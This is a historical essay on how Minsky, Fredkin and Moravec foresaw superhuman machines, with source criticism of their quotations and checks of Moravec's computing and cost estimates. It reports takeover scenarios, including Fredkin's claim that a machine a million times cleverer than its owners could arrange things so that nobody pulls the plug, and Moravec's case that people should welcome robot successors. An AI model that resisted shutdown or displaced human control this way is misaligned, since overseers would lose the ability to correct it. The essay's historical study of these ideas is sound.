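Historians should not cite **the forecast of three to eight years** as Minsky's without also citing his denial. He rejected this sentence specifically, it is far more precise than his other forecasts, and Darrach was an unreliable reporter. Minsky did expect machines to reach human intelligence, and he may well have talked to Darrach about it happening soon, but the range of years is doubtful. To show how optimistic Minsky was, a historian can instead quote the 1967 textbook, where the wording is his own.

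**The idea that people could lose control of machines** is certainly Minsky's. The 1966 passage is enough to establish this without Darrach, and Minsky returned to the danger in his 1984 epilogue to Vinge's novel. Darrach's quotation is the only source for the stronger claim that people might never get control back. That claim is a natural extension of the 1966 passage, since superior machines would presumably be hard to overrule, but Minsky did not make it there.

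Darrach is the only source for the exact wording about sufferance and pets. No specific denial of it is known, and it does not contradict anything Minsky signed, so it is less doubtful than the forecast. But the lack of a denial is weak support, because the full rebuttal is missing and the reporter had probably made up a scene elsewhere in the same article. A careful citation would therefore say that *Life* quoted Minsky as making the remark. The joke has also changed in retelling. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* dates it to 1967 and has Minsky predicting that within 10 years computers "won't even keep us as pets".

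## Fredkin: artificial intelligence as the next stage of evolution

McCorduck (2019), in *This Could Be Important*, recalls Minsky's MIT colleague Edward Fredkin joking more than forty years earlier that mature AIs would find humans dull and might keep them as pets. *Life* had already attributed the joke to Minsky in 1970. The two men were friends, so either could have picked it up from the other. McCorduck's memory makes it slightly more likely that Minsky said it to Darrach, although Fredkin could also have read it in the magazine.

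Fredkin shared some of Minsky's fears about control, but he also ranked AI alongside the beginning of the universe and the beginning of life.

### A professor without a degree

Fredkin was born in Los Angeles in 1934. In an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2013), he remembers buying things such as fluorescent paints from about the age of ten, and liking to make money. He dropped out of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in his second year, joined the Air Force and qualified as a fighter pilot. In 1956 the Air Force sent him to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for computing courses, because it needed people to test a new air-defence system. According to *Did the Universe Just Happen?*, by the journalist Robert Wright (1988), the testing went to outside experts instead, and for probably more than a year nobody gave Fredkin anything to do. He spent the time programming IBM's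 biggest computer.

In 1962 Fredkin founded Information International, which built machines that read data from photographic film into computers. Its first job was to read the records of ocean-current meters, and the Air Force soon wanted the same for its radar films. The company sold shares to the public in January 1969, which made him worth more than $10 million on paper, according to the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram in *Programmer of the Universe*. The next year he bought a Caribbean island. He thought a third world war might be close and hoped the fallout would not reach that far south.

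Minsky and J. C. R. Licklider, Fredkin's former boss at Bolt Beranek and Newman, persuaded MIT to hire Fredkin as a visiting professor in 1968. He became a full professor after barely a year of teaching, and directed Project MAC from 1971 to 1974. Minsky also sat on the board of Fredkin's company and owned some of its stock. Given these ties, the two were not independent sources when they agreed about the future of machines.

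Fredkin published little. Wolfram counts a 1960 paper on a way of storing text as essentially Fredkin's only academic publication for two decades. Most of what people know about his opinions comes from interviews, unpublished drafts and the memories of friends. His memory for dates was poor. He told Wolfram that he had run a program in 1961, but when Wolfram went through Fredkin's papers, he found no sign of it before 1970.

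One early exception is a long survey Fredkin published in 1963 on time-sharing, the technique that lets many people use one computer at once. Its main text ended with what Wolfram calls a vision of AI taking over from humans. The survey appeared two years before Good's paper on the intelligence explosion and three years before Minsky's passage in *Scientific American*.

### What Fredkin told McCorduck

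McCorduck interviewed Fredkin for *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of AI. He told her that artificial intelligences with goals of their own would come sooner or later, whatever people did, though he allowed that people might postpone or even avoid them. He thought it would be very hard to keep a machine enslaved if it were a million times cleverer than its owner. He also thought people could not rely on pulling the plug, because such a machine could arrange things so that nobody would.

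In *Life*, Minsky answered the same suggestion by pointing to a country's dependence on its machines and its fear of the Russians. Fredkin's reply relies only on the machine's cleverness. But cleverness is only useful to a machine that can act on the world somehow, and a machine that did nothing except answer typed questions would have to work through the people who read its answers. Fredkin's point is therefore strongest if a very clever machine could talk people into things, and weakest if its owners kept it isolated and were hard to persuade.

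Fredkin also expected these machines to have very little to say to people. He imagined two of them, Sam and George, standing side by side to exchange information as fast as possible. If someone asked what they were talking about, Sam could only answer that they were talking about things in general, because no fuller answer would mean anything to that person. In the time it took to ask the question, the machines would have said more to each other than all the people who ever lived. Fredkin compared people to a chimpanzee that has learned sign language and will discuss bananas and being tickled, but can't be interested in disarmament.

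The comparison with the chimpanzee may exaggerate the gap between people and such a machine. People can often follow explanations of things they could never have discovered, as students do when they learn a famous proof. A machine that wanted to explain itself could probably explain more to a person than a person can to a chimpanzee. Whether it would want to is a harder question. A machine that was merely indifferent to people could still harm them, just as people have cleared much of the chimpanzees' forest without bearing them any ill will.

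### The international laboratory

Fredkin told McCorduck that once machines became intelligent they would improve very quickly, and do in hours what had taken human societies tens of thousands of years. This is a far more extreme forecast than the few months that *Life* attributed to Minsky. If it happened at Stanford, Fredkin said, Stanford's AI laboratory might suddenly have immense power. He worried more about a laboratory taking over the world than about the United States doing so.

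He therefore wanted an international laboratory, where countries would develop AI together instead of racing each other. John McCarthy, who ran the Stanford laboratory, opposed the idea. McCarthy thought the Soviet Union would take all the technology it could get, contribute nothing, and run its own secret laboratory that stayed slightly ahead of the shared one. Fredkin accepted that McCarthy might be right, but said he had heard of no better plan.

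McCarthy had strong feelings about the Soviet Union. His parents had been active communists, and he spoke Russian and often visited the country. According to a story Fredkin told Wolfram, McCarthy was preparing to move there and give up his American citizenship, until Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia in 1968.

The speed Fredkin predicted makes his plan more attractive but also makes McCarthy's objection more serious. If a machine can make thousands of years of progress in an afternoon, whoever builds one first wins everything, so countries have good reason to agree not to race. But a secret laboratory would then need a lead of only a few days to win. The plan could work if the shared laboratory attracted so many of the best researchers that no country could keep up on its own, or if inspectors could find secret laboratories. If progress were slower, countries would gain less by cheating,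 but they would also have less need for the shared laboratory.

No such laboratory was ever set up. Fredkin came closest to sharing technology between East and West in the 1980s, with a scheme to sell personal computers to the Soviet Union. In 1984 he gave a talk in the Kremlin and convinced his audience that he wanted to make the world safer by balancing the two sides' technical abilities. He gave the Reagan administration a different reason: personal computers would break the Soviet state's control of information. That November the Soviet Academy of Sciences ordered 100 machines and hoped to buy 10,000 more. American export controls caused delays, but Fredkin eventually shipped some. They were ordinary computers, and the scheme did nothing about the danger he had described to McCorduck.

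### Two sayings and their dates

Fredkin's best-known remark ranks AI with the creation of the universe and the appearance of life. He makes it in a BBC archive clip, *Scientist, Edward Fredkin on historic significance of AI; 1982*, which is dated 21 March 1982 and has a file name linking it to the science series *Horizon*. The first of his three great events is the creation of the universe, "obviously the biggest and most important". The second is the appearance of life, an "almost magical organising principle". The third is artificial intelligence, which he calls a very different kind of life, with possibilities for intellectual achievement that are hard to imagine. He describes AI as equal in importance, probably meaning equal to the appearance of life, since he had already called the creation of the universe the most important event.

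Fredkin had very likely said this before he said it on camera in 1982. Ray Kurzweil's *Turing's Prophecy* (2001), a talk the inventor and futurist first gave in 1995, opens with a long quotation from Fredkin that includes the three events in different words. The quotation appears to come from McCorduck's book. If so, the idea dates from the 1970s.

Fredkin's other saying, that AI is the next step in evolution, is harder to date to the 1970s. Writers usually take it from *The Second Self* (1984), a study of how people think about computers by the MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle. Turkle spent years on the interviews, so Fredkin may have said it before 1984, but that doesn't show he said it in the 1970s. A historian of the 1970s can safely use his remarks to McCorduck, but the saying about evolution is best dated to 1984.

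The two sayings also differ in meaning, since the first is about how important AI is, while the second places AI after human beings in a sequence and suggests that the sequence was leading to AI.

### The universe as a computation

Fredkin ranked AI so highly partly because he believed that the universe is literally a computer. He explained this to Wright using cellular automata, grids of cells that switch on or off at every tick of a clock. Every cell follows the same rule, and its next state depends only on its own current state and those of its neighbours.

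In one of Fredkin's favourite rules, a cell is on if an odd number of cells in a group of five were on at the previous tick. The group consists of the cell itself and the cells above, below, left and right of it. The first steps are easy to work out by hand:

1. Start with a single cell switched on.
2. After one tick, that cell and its four neighbours are on, which makes a small cross.
3. After two ticks, the arms of the cross have gone out. The original cell is still on, and so are four others, each two squares away from it.

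The single cell has made four copies of itself, though copying is not part of the rule. A group of five cells can be in 32 different states, and a rule assigns on or off to each, so there are about 4.3 billion possible rules. Fredkin believed that one of the rules for a three-dimensional grid runs the universe. An electron would then be a pattern that moves across the grid, much as a picture moves across a stadium when spectators hold up coloured cards without leaving their seats.

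Fredkin had the idea, at least in outline, before he talked to McCorduck. In 1969 he wrote an unpublished draft that discusses whether the universe is a simulation on a giant computer. Wolfram found the draft among Fredkin's papers.

Fredkin told Wright that there are three great philosophical questions: what life is, what thinking is, and how the universe works. These closely match the three great events. Fredkin considered physics, life and thinking all to be information processes. In his account, life is one because DNA stores information and the body of a mouse results when a process carries out the DNA's instructions. He also held that only the pattern of the information matters, whatever carries it. He thought a carbon atom is a certain arrangement of bits and would be the same atom if the bits consisted of something else.

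It follows that the brain's material gives it no special power to think, and that a computer that went through the right process would think too. Wright says that Fredkin believed intelligence "can be mechanized without limit". Fredkin also put up a $100,000 prize for the first program to beat the world chess champion.

Most of this argument depends only on the claim about thinking, not on the universe being a computer, so someone who finds Fredkin's physics absurd can still expect thinking machines. Minsky accepted the claim about thinking when he called the brain a computer made of meat, but he was never convinced by the physics. Neither was Richard Feynman, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist and one of Fredkin's closest friends. Even if the physics is right, it doesn't support the words "without limit", since a finite number of cells can do only a finite amount of computing. It also gives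 no way to estimate how far above human intelligence that limit lies, or how soon anyone will get near it.

Fredkin's physics had few supporters. He could not give Wright a single line of reasoning that led to it, and compared his evidence to the footprints and droppings of an animal he had never seen. Wolfram, who had also studied cellular automata, often told him that twentieth-century physics ruled out a fixed grid. Philip Morrison, a physicist at MIT, reportedly told students that if Fredkin had been a cheese merchant, he would have thought the universe was a big cheese. Rolf Landauer of IBM asked what the computer runs on. Fredkin answered that nobody inside the universe can find out, just as people in a simulation could never tell what kind of machine was running it. If he was right, no experiment could ever detect the computer.

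Fredkin went on to ask why the universe exists. The only way to learn what many cellular automata will do is to run them step by step. Even an all-powerful God, he said, would have to go through every step. He concluded that the universe may be running to answer a question that nothing could answer faster. He said he had no religious belief, but he thought it likely that this universe is "a consequence of something I would call intelligent".

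### Evolution without stages

Natural selection favours whatever helps organisms leave descendants where they live. Sometimes that is a bigger brain, but the ancestors of tapeworms did well by losing their guts. Bacteria are among the oldest forms of life and are still far more numerous than animals. Biologists do not see evolution as a staircase with people on the top step for now, as the saying that AI is the next step in evolution implies. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that life started out about as simple as it could be, so some of it was bound to become more complex by chance, without any drive in that direction.

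Computers do not descend from people in the biological sense either. Engineers design them, companies and governments pay for them, and any of these could decide to stop. Calling the result evolution makes these decisions look like something that merely happens to people. But Fredkin's plan for a laboratory makes sense only if the decisions matter.

Even if evolution had a direction, that would not determine who ought to inherit the earth, because displacing others does not show that a species deserves to replace them. The Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley argued similarly in his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893) that moral progress depends on resisting the struggle for existence, not imitating it.

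Fredkin's recorded remarks allow a partial reply, because his ranking of three events does not require evolution to be an ascent toward a goal. An event can be enormously important without being the goal of anything, and most of Huxley's followers would presumably agree that machines becoming far more intelligent than people would matter a great deal. The objection therefore weakens the saying about evolution much more than the remark to the BBC.

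He could also say that he never meant evolution in the biologist's narrow sense. In his cosmology the universe is computing an answer, so it has a direction of a kind. But he told Wright that he made no assumptions about what the question was or who wanted to know. Machines might help to answer it, or people might, or neither might make any difference. If there is no shortcut to the answer, nobody inside the universe can foresee which of its inhabitants the computation needs. Engineers might still predict that clever machines will come, since some features of a complicated process are easy to foresee, but they could not know that the universe was meant to produce them.

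The passage that Kurzweil quotes is more modest than either saying about whether machines have a right to succeed humans. "Humans are okay," Fredkin says. "I'm glad to be one." He says that machines already dig ditches better than people do, and cranes lift more, and that this does not make him feel bad. He mentions John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam hammer, and says that intellectuals now face their own steam hammer. He thinks they need not feel threatened, because the idea that people have to be the best in the universe is "kind of far fetched". He asks people to accept that machines will surpass them but, unlike Moravec, who came to regard robots as humanity's rightful heirs, he does not say here that people should make way.

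But people can control a crane that is stronger than they are because a driver uses judgement to decide what it lifts. If machines have better judgement too, the comparison is no longer reassuring. Fredkin had made the same point to McCorduck when he doubted that anyone could keep a machine as a slave if it was a million times cleverer than they were.

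## Moravec: robots as humanity's successors

Unlike Minsky and Fredkin, Hans Moravec calculated when computers would be powerful enough to match people and argued that people should be glad to leave the future to machines. According to his *Biography*, he was born in Austria in 1948, grew up in Montreal, and built his first robot at ten from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor. He was at Stanford from 1971 to 1980, where John McCarthy was one of his two thesis advisers.

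Moravec's robot cart had to find its way around obstacles while a large remote computer interpreted the pictures from its camera. Moravec reported in his thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), that the cart could cross a 20-metre indoor course in about five hours. He thought the computer was far too slow for the job, and his ideas about the future of humanity grew out of that complaint.

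### The essays

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec remembers first writing up the argument in 1974. It contradicted McCarthy, who held that existing computers were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. McCarthy joked that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

The earliest version that can be read today is Moravec's *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976). His list of *Publications* dates it to May 1975, but the text is dated 12 May 1976 and cites magazine articles from that spring, so it is at least a revision. Moravec wrote it for colleagues. He argued that their computers were about a million times too weak to match a human nervous system, and that his colleagues avoided saying so partly for fear of losing funding. The essay does not discuss machines replacing people, and almost half of it is a design for connecting a very large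 number of small processors so that any of them can send a message to any other.

Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) discusses that subject. He first drafted it in July 1976, ten weeks after the date on the earlier essay. The 1978 text is a revision that mentions a chess tournament of March 1977, so the first draft may have been different. But in September 1977 he combined the two essays as *Intelligent Machines*, subtitled "How to get there from here and What to do afterwards". The earlier essay doesn't discuss what to do afterwards, so that part very probably came from the 1976 draft. In the 1978 revision he cut the technical design to a few pages. *Analog*, a science-fiction magazine that also carried articles on science, printed this revision in February 1979.

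Moravec's chapter *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978) covers the same subjects for readers interested in space travel. It gives later dates and a higher price, and adds an argument about the Soviet Union and a plan for robot factories in the asteroids. The chapter did not appear in a book until January 1982, so only the *Analog* article could have been read by a wide public in the 1970s.

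### The estimate from vision

Moravec's term "human equivalence" means that a machine has the information-processing power of a human nervous system. To find out how far away this was, he compared people with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. His first comparison deals only with sight. Biologists had found that the neurons of the retina, at the back of the eye, perform simple operations on the image, such as detecting edges or movement. Moravec assumed that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, does as much work for its size as the retina, and Moravec reasoned as follows:

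1. The optic nerve has a million fibres, so the brain receives the equivalent of a picture with a million points.
2. The visual cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation. It can therefore perform 1,000 operations on each picture.
3. The eye can process ten pictures a second. Human vision therefore performs 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 operations a second, each on a million points.
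4. A PDP-10 with a carefully written program needs 160 seconds for one such operation.
5. The gap is 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million.

He then cut this to 100,000, because a program does not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture. He did not calculate this reduction, which he called an order of magnitude although it is a factor of 16. McCarthy wrote in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that he wanted a larger one.

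The figure of 100,000 is for vision alone. In the *Endless Frontier* chapter, Moravec took the visual cortex to be about a tenth of the brain, which makes the whole brain equal to a million PDP-10s. He also mistakenly wrote there that ten thousand operations a second are 3 million an hour, when they are 36 million. Dividing 3 million by the 30 operations an hour that a computer could manage gives 100,000 again, but dividing the correct figure gives 1.2 million. The error happens to have about the same effect as the reduction in the *Analog* article, which he does not mention in the chapter.

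The method compares neurons and programs at the same job, so it can be used without knowing how much computing a single neuron does. But it relies on the retina being typical. If the neurons of the cortex work less efficiently than those of the retina, or do something quite different, the thickness of the cortex is a poor guide to how much a computer would have to do.

### The estimate from compute power

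For his second estimate Moravec needed a measure that would fit both a whole brain and a computer. He started from the idea that things which compute do something unexpected, whereas a rock is entirely predictable and computes nothing. Suppose that a device can go from its present state to any of N next states, all equally likely, and that the change takes t seconds. Then

compute power = log₂ N / t bits per second.

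A switch that can be on or off has two possible next states, so each change carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If it can change a thousand times a second, its compute power is 1,000 bits per second. Two independent switches have four possible joint states, so they have twice the power.

Moravec treated the brain as 40 billion such switches. Each neuron either fires or does not, and can change about once a millisecond. Together they have 2 to the power of 40 billion possible next states, so log₂ N is 40 billion. Dividing by a thousandth of a second gives 40 × 10¹² bits per second.

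A PDP-10 carried out about a million instructions per second. Each instruction could be any of 2⁵ kinds and involve any of 2⁴ accumulators, which are small stores for numbers in use, and any of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That makes 2²⁷ possibilities, or 27 bits per instruction and 27 million bits per second. However, the order of the instructions often makes no difference to the result, and Moravec assumed for simplicity that it never does. The logarithm of the number of possible orders for a million instructions is about 18.5 million, and subtracting it leaves 8.5 million bits per second.

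Moravec described the brain's power as about a million times as great, but 40 × 10¹² divided by 8.5 × 10⁶ is 4.7 million. Only dividing by the uncorrected 27 million gives a ratio close to his, 1.5 million. He also wrote in the same essays that animals of nearly human intelligence have about 100 billion neurons, which would make the ratio almost 12 million.

A side calculation in the *Analog* article changes the ratio much more. For the brain, Moravec considered all the ways evolution might have connected the neurons, but for the computer he counted only what its fixed wiring allows. He calculated that the PDP-10 would reach 10¹² bits per second if engineers could rewire its 100,000 or so components for every task, which would make the brain only 40 times as powerful. In the later chapter he estimated that rewiring would multiply the computer's power by 1,000, which would make the brain about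 4,000 times as powerful. He preferred the ratio of a million because writing a program is far easier than designing a circuit. That is a sensible practical reason, but it means the ratio partly reflects how convenient programming is.

The formula also counts every change of state, useful or not. It would give forty billion switches flipping at random the same compute power as Moravec's estimate for the brain, even though the switches would not be thinking.

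A real neuron is also more than a switch, because it receives signals through thousands of connections whose strength changes with experience, and the exact timing of its pulses can matter. Moravec admitted in the 1970s that his assumptions were open to attack. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he conceded that the computing power he was by then allowing for each neuron was probably too small to simulate a real one. He argued that a program need only do the job of a whole group of neurons, as in the estimate from vision. This is plausible for the retina, because biologists knew what its job was. They did not know this for most of the brain, so a programmer might have to imitate the neurons there one by one.

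### A million dollars by 1988

Moravec used prices to turn the ratio into a date. In his table, a transistor cost $100 in 1951 and a twentieth of a cent in 1976, a 200,000-fold fall in 25 years. He summed this up as a tenfold fall every five years.

Moravec expected a much steeper fall over the next five years. When a component became cheap enough for a mass market, as transistors had with portable radios, manufacturers competed harder and the price could drop a hundredfold in five years. Small processors were about to go into washing machines, televisions, sewing machines and cars. He therefore predicted a hundredfold fall in five years and the usual tenfold fall in the next five, for a total of a thousandfold.

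A bulk buyer could get an LSI-11, a small computer, for about $1,000, with enough memory to make it only somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. A million of them would cost $1 billion and, by Moravec's estimate, match one person. If the price fell a thousandfold in ten years, the same power would cost $1 million by about 1988, counting from 1978. The same passage appears in the text of May 1976, where ten years would mean 1986, so Moravec evidently reprinted the forecast without updating its starting point.

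Moravec thought the price of human equivalence would fall to that of a pocket calculator in another 15 years, by about 2003. At the usual rate, $1 million would fall only to $1,000 in 15 years, and the cheapest calculator in his table cost $5. His forecast therefore required prices to keep falling almost as fast as in the exceptional five years. He expected cheap robot labour to help with this.

Errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power make surprisingly little difference to such a forecast. If prices fall tenfold every five years, raising the estimate from one million to 4.7 million delays human equivalence by a little over three years. Even if every neuron needs a thousand times as much computing as Moravec allowed, the delay is 15 years. The rate at which prices fall matters more. Without the exceptional five years, the machine of 1988 would have cost $10 million.

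In the *Endless Frontier* chapter, Moravec left out the exceptional five years and started from supercomputers instead of small machines:

| | Moravec in *Analog* | Moravec in the *Endless Frontier* chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Small computer for $1,000, worth almost one PDP-10 | Supercomputer for $10 million, worth 100 PDP-10s |
| Number needed to match one person | 1 million | 10,000 |
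| Cost at the time | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected fall in price | 1,000-fold in 10 years | 10,000-fold in 20 years |
| Result | $1 million, about 1988 | $10 million, about 1998 |

Moravec made both forecasts in about the same year, but in the later one he predicted that the machine would cost ten times as much and arrive ten years later. His estimate of the brain was the same in both. He changed the date again in later decades.

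### Whether software would keep pace

Even a computer with the power of a brain would need a program. In *Analog*, Moravec asked readers to suppose that software development would keep up with hardware. He said this should become easier because "big computers are great programming aids".

Moravec was optimistic mainly because octopuses, birds and mammals had each evolved some intelligence separately. He described a film in which an octopus encounters a lobster in a corked glass bowl. The octopus probes the bowl, goes back to its lair several times, then returns, holds the bowl with three tentacles and pulls out the cork with another. Moravec thought that if evolution could produce such behaviour by trial and error, engineers should not find intelligence impossibly difficult to produce.

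In the later chapter, Moravec turned this into a timetable. Evolution had taken about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, another 300 million to get to simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to get to people. Technology was moving in steps of 30 years, with electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950, what he called semi-intelligent machines by 1980, and truly smart machines by 2010. The steps are equal largely because of which events he chose, and nothing in biology guarantees that engineers will take the last one as quickly as the others. Octopuses and crows, which fall well short of human reasoning, are good evidence that clever animals evolve repeatedly, but much weaker evidence that human intelligence is easy to reach.

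Moravec also compared AI to flight. With a powerful enough engine, even a clumsy aeroplane flies, and its builders can then improve it by experiment. He believed that researchers already had crude solutions to most problems in AI and lacked only the computing power to run them.

McCarthy called this last claim "simply false". He thought the ideas of 1976 might not produce human-level intelligence even on a computer a billion times as powerful, while the right program might achieve it on an existing one. He granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

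McCarthy also found a way to test the claim on existing computers. If human vision performs 1,000 operations on a picture and a PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each, the PDP-10 can process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times as much computer time. A newer model would need about nine hours. If speed were all that was missing, Moravec could have left the computer running overnight and shown his colleagues a machine that understood a single picture as well as a person does. He could not, which suggests that nobody knew what the 1,000 operations should be.

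Moravec's experience with the cart provides a partial answer. His program took several minutes to process each picture, and he often had to wait for dozens of pictures to learn whether a change had improved it. Many promising ideas would have made it 10 or 100 times slower, so one trial would have taken days or weeks. A researcher who gets one result every two days is unlikely to discover how vision works. Faster computers would therefore help people find the right program as well as run it. This is a good argument for buying them, but it doesn't establish how many experiments the search will take.

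The argument continued for decades. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), Moravec wrote that McCarthy's view could seem plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears deliver more data than the computers could handle. In a 1998 exchange with Moravec, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that researchers in some parts of AI blamed slow progress on the amount of knowledge they had to put into their programs. If they were right, these programs would not automatically improve as computers got faster. Minsky and Papert had described such a shortage of everyday knowledge in their 1970 proposal. The dispute may partly be about different abilities, since a machine equal to a person would need a great deal of calculation to see and a great deal of knowledge to understand a fable.

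### From cheaper labour to a world of machines

Moravec then asked what would happen if machines became as clever as people. They would cost less than people to produce and maintain, so their owners could put more of them to work with the same resources. They would never tire, and each could specialise in one task. Some would program and engineer the next generation, which would be smarter and cheaper still, much as in Good's intelligence explosion. Moravec saw no reason for improvement to stop at the human level, and concluded that people would "simply be outclassed", however benevolent the machines were.

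Moravec's forecast differs from Minsky's on the point about benevolence. In *Life*, people lose control because they depend on machines whose aims may differ from theirs. Moravec's machines may follow every instruction and still displace people, just as a better and cheaper product displaces an older one. Controlling the machines would not prevent this unless people also decided not to use them for some kinds of work.

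Moravec did not think they could hold to such a decision. He thought societies were subject to evolution, so those that could expand fastest would eventually dominate. In the later chapter, he applied this to the Cold War. He argued that if the United States alone stopped developing technology, it would fall to the Soviet army or to the economic success of its trading partners, and the ideals behind its decision would lose all influence. Fredkin had hoped that countries could agree not to race, but Moravec considered worldwide restraint evil and so unlikely that he called it a miracle.

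Moravec thought the outcome would be decided in space. The physicist Gerard O'Neill was promoting large orbiting colonies in the 1970s, and Moravec expected people to build some. But robots would not need the air, pressure, gravity and radiation protection that people need in space. By Moravec's figures, the Apollo programme had cost $40 billion to put people on the moon, while the Viking project had cost $1 billion to land machines on Mars. Robots could turn material from the moon or the asteroids into factories that built more robots, and their numbers would double much faster than the number of human colonists.

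From this Moravec concluded that the ratio of people to machines would approach zero. He gave no growth rates, but the ratio would approach zero if machines kept multiplying at any consistently higher rate than people. For example, if the number of people doubled every 50 years and the number of machines every five, after 50 years there would be twice as many people and 1,024 times as many machines. The ratio would have fallen to 1/512 of its original value, even though the human population had grown.

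The human population could therefore grow even as the ratio fell, as Moravec acknowledged in the later chapter. In the harsher *Analog* article, he wrote that the people in mixed societies would become "a parasitic drag" and that communities with fewer people would grow faster. The fate of the slower communities would depend on whether the faster ones wanted their resources. Moravec called machines "alternative inhabitants of our ecological niche", which implies that they would compete with people for the same things, but he also expected them to flourish in places where people cannot live. If most machines wanted sunlight and asteroids, people might keep the earth for a long time.

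Simon argued that people would keep the work in which machines had the smallest advantage. This counts against the claim that nobody would employ people, but it does not guarantee them a living wage. If a robot can do a person's work for less than the price of the person's food, the person needs some other income, such as a share in the robots.

### Moravec's reasons for welcoming successors

Moravec predicted that a descendant of human culture, though not of human genes, would inherit the universe. He then moved from forecasting to recommending, writing that this "may not be as bad as it sounds" and giving several reasons.

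Moravec suggested that the machines would preserve what people care about, including the information in their minds and genes, and could then bring back human beings, or a whole human community, if a suitable occasion arose. In the *Analog* article, he wrote that the machines could do this and "probably should" for their own benefit. In the later chapter, he wrote that they "will certainly" do it, but gave no further argument for the change.

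He also reminded readers that they were going to die anyway. He argued that they could hope for immortality only through their children and their culture, so they should be happy to see that culture become as capable as possible. He was asking people to think of robots roughly as parents think of children who outdo them. Many people do care about what happens after they die, but parents who are proud of gifted children do not usually expect those children to be the last generation of humans, and someone who hopes for grandchildren may not accept robots instead.

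The third reason was survival. Moravec thought that a disaster such as a deadly virus or an asteroid would strike sooner or later, and that a large and varied civilisation would cope with it better than a small one. He added that a culture which grows fast enough has a chance of surviving for ever. His claim is mathematically sound. With a constant 10 per cent risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving 50 centuries is about half a per cent. If growth halves the risk every century, from 10 per cent in the first to 5 per cent in the second and so on, the chance of surviving for ever is about 81 per cent.

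This is his best argument for spreading into space, but it gives little reason to hurry. Asteroids large enough to threaten humanity strike many millions of years apart, so spending a century or two on making machines safe would add almost nothing to that danger. The halving of the risk also has to include risks from the machines. If machines replace people entirely, only the culture survives, and Moravec had to show that this counts as humanity's survival.

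Success in competition also does not prove that the winner is better in any other sense. Societies may expand quickly by being inventive or by treating their members ruthlessly. Moravec did not say outright that whatever wins is good, and he meant his reasons about culture and survival to stand on their own. But the first of them conflicts with his account of competition. If communities with fewer people grow faster because people are a burden, then communities that use no resources to preserve human minds and genes should grow slightly faster still. Storage might take so few resources that the difference hardly matters, and some of the information might be useful. Even then, the machines would decide whether there was occasion to bring people back, and his forecast gives them no motive to do so.

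### Moving a mind neuron by neuron

For "the egomaniacs among us", who would rather not leave everything to their successors, Moravec suggested another possibility. People could become machines themselves. He rejected genetic engineering because a redesigned human being would still consist of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures. The procedure Moravec described instead goes like this:

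1. A surgeon, probably a robot, opens the skull of a fully conscious patient and examines a clump of about 100 neurons without damaging them.
2. It writes a program that simulates the clump and runs it on a computer beside the patient, with wires that give the simulation the same inputs as the neurons.
3. The patient gets a button that switches between the neurons and the simulation, and presses it several times. There should be no difference.
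4. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon connects the simulation permanently and removes the neurons.
5. The surgeon goes on to the next clump, until the whole mind is running on the computer.

In the later chapter, Moravec called this "transmigration" and imagined the patient receiving a new body in a style and colour of their choice. The patient could then think a thousand times faster, keep copies of themselves in case of accidents, and travel as a signal from one computer to another.

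Forty billion neurons make 400 million clumps. At one clump a second, the operation would last almost 13 years, so the surgeon would have to work on many clumps at once. The procedure also requires much more detailed knowledge of neurons than Moravec's estimate of the brain's power did, because the estimate counted each neuron as an on-off switch, while the surgeon records the structure and chemistry of every clump. A computer just large enough to be human-equivalent by that estimate might therefore be far too small to simulate a patient's brain. Moravec partly allowed for this by letting the surgeon combine several simulations into one more efficient program.

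The philosophical argument depends on the change being gradual. No single step seems to end the patient's life, since losing 100 neurons out of 40 billion is trivial and the simulation does their work. Moravec therefore suggests that the patient is still there at the end. Like Fredkin, he assumed that a mind is a pattern and that the material does not matter. The button is a weaker test than it looks, because a patient whose simulation sends exactly the same signals as the neurons will say that nothing has changed, whether or not the simulation contributes to conscious experience as the neurons did. The patient's report will reassure someone who already believes that experience depends only on the pattern, but it gives others no reason to be convinced.

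Moravec accepted that one program could run on two machines and produce two people with different memories. Both would remember pressing the button, but they would be two different people from then on, so they could not both be the patient. A backup copy might therefore comfort a patient's family more than the patient.

Moravec expected that people who turned their minds into programs to keep up with the machines would before long lose the separate selves they had hoped to save. They could exchange memories and skills, and since others would usually have better ones, they would be overwhelmingly tempted to replace their own. In the *Analog* article he foresaw "a gradual erosion of individuality" and a powerful community mind. He wanted to add the minds of dolphins, elephants, whales and perhaps giant squid, until all life on earth formed a single consciousness that spread outwards from the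 solar system.

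## Weizenbaum's 1976 attack on AI researchers' visions

Joseph Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason* early in 1976, a few months before Moravec drafted his essay on humanity's successors. Weizenbaum doubted that machines would soon match people. He also thought that trying to build a machine in the image of a person was wrong, and that talking about people as if they were machines was already doing damage.

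Weizenbaum was born in Berlin in 1923, and his Jewish family fled to the United States when he was 13. The magazine Computers and People (1976), which reprinted a little of the book's preface and all of its introduction, notes that he had helped General Electric build Bank of America's first computer system for deposit accounts. He later became a professor at MIT, and his doubts about his colleagues' plans began with a program he wrote there.

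### ELIZA

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. People typed sentences in English, and the program typed replies. A separate script supplied the rules for each kind of conversation. The most famous script, DOCTOR, parodied a Rogerian psychotherapist, who gets patients to talk mainly by repeating their own statements back to them. It worked roughly like this:

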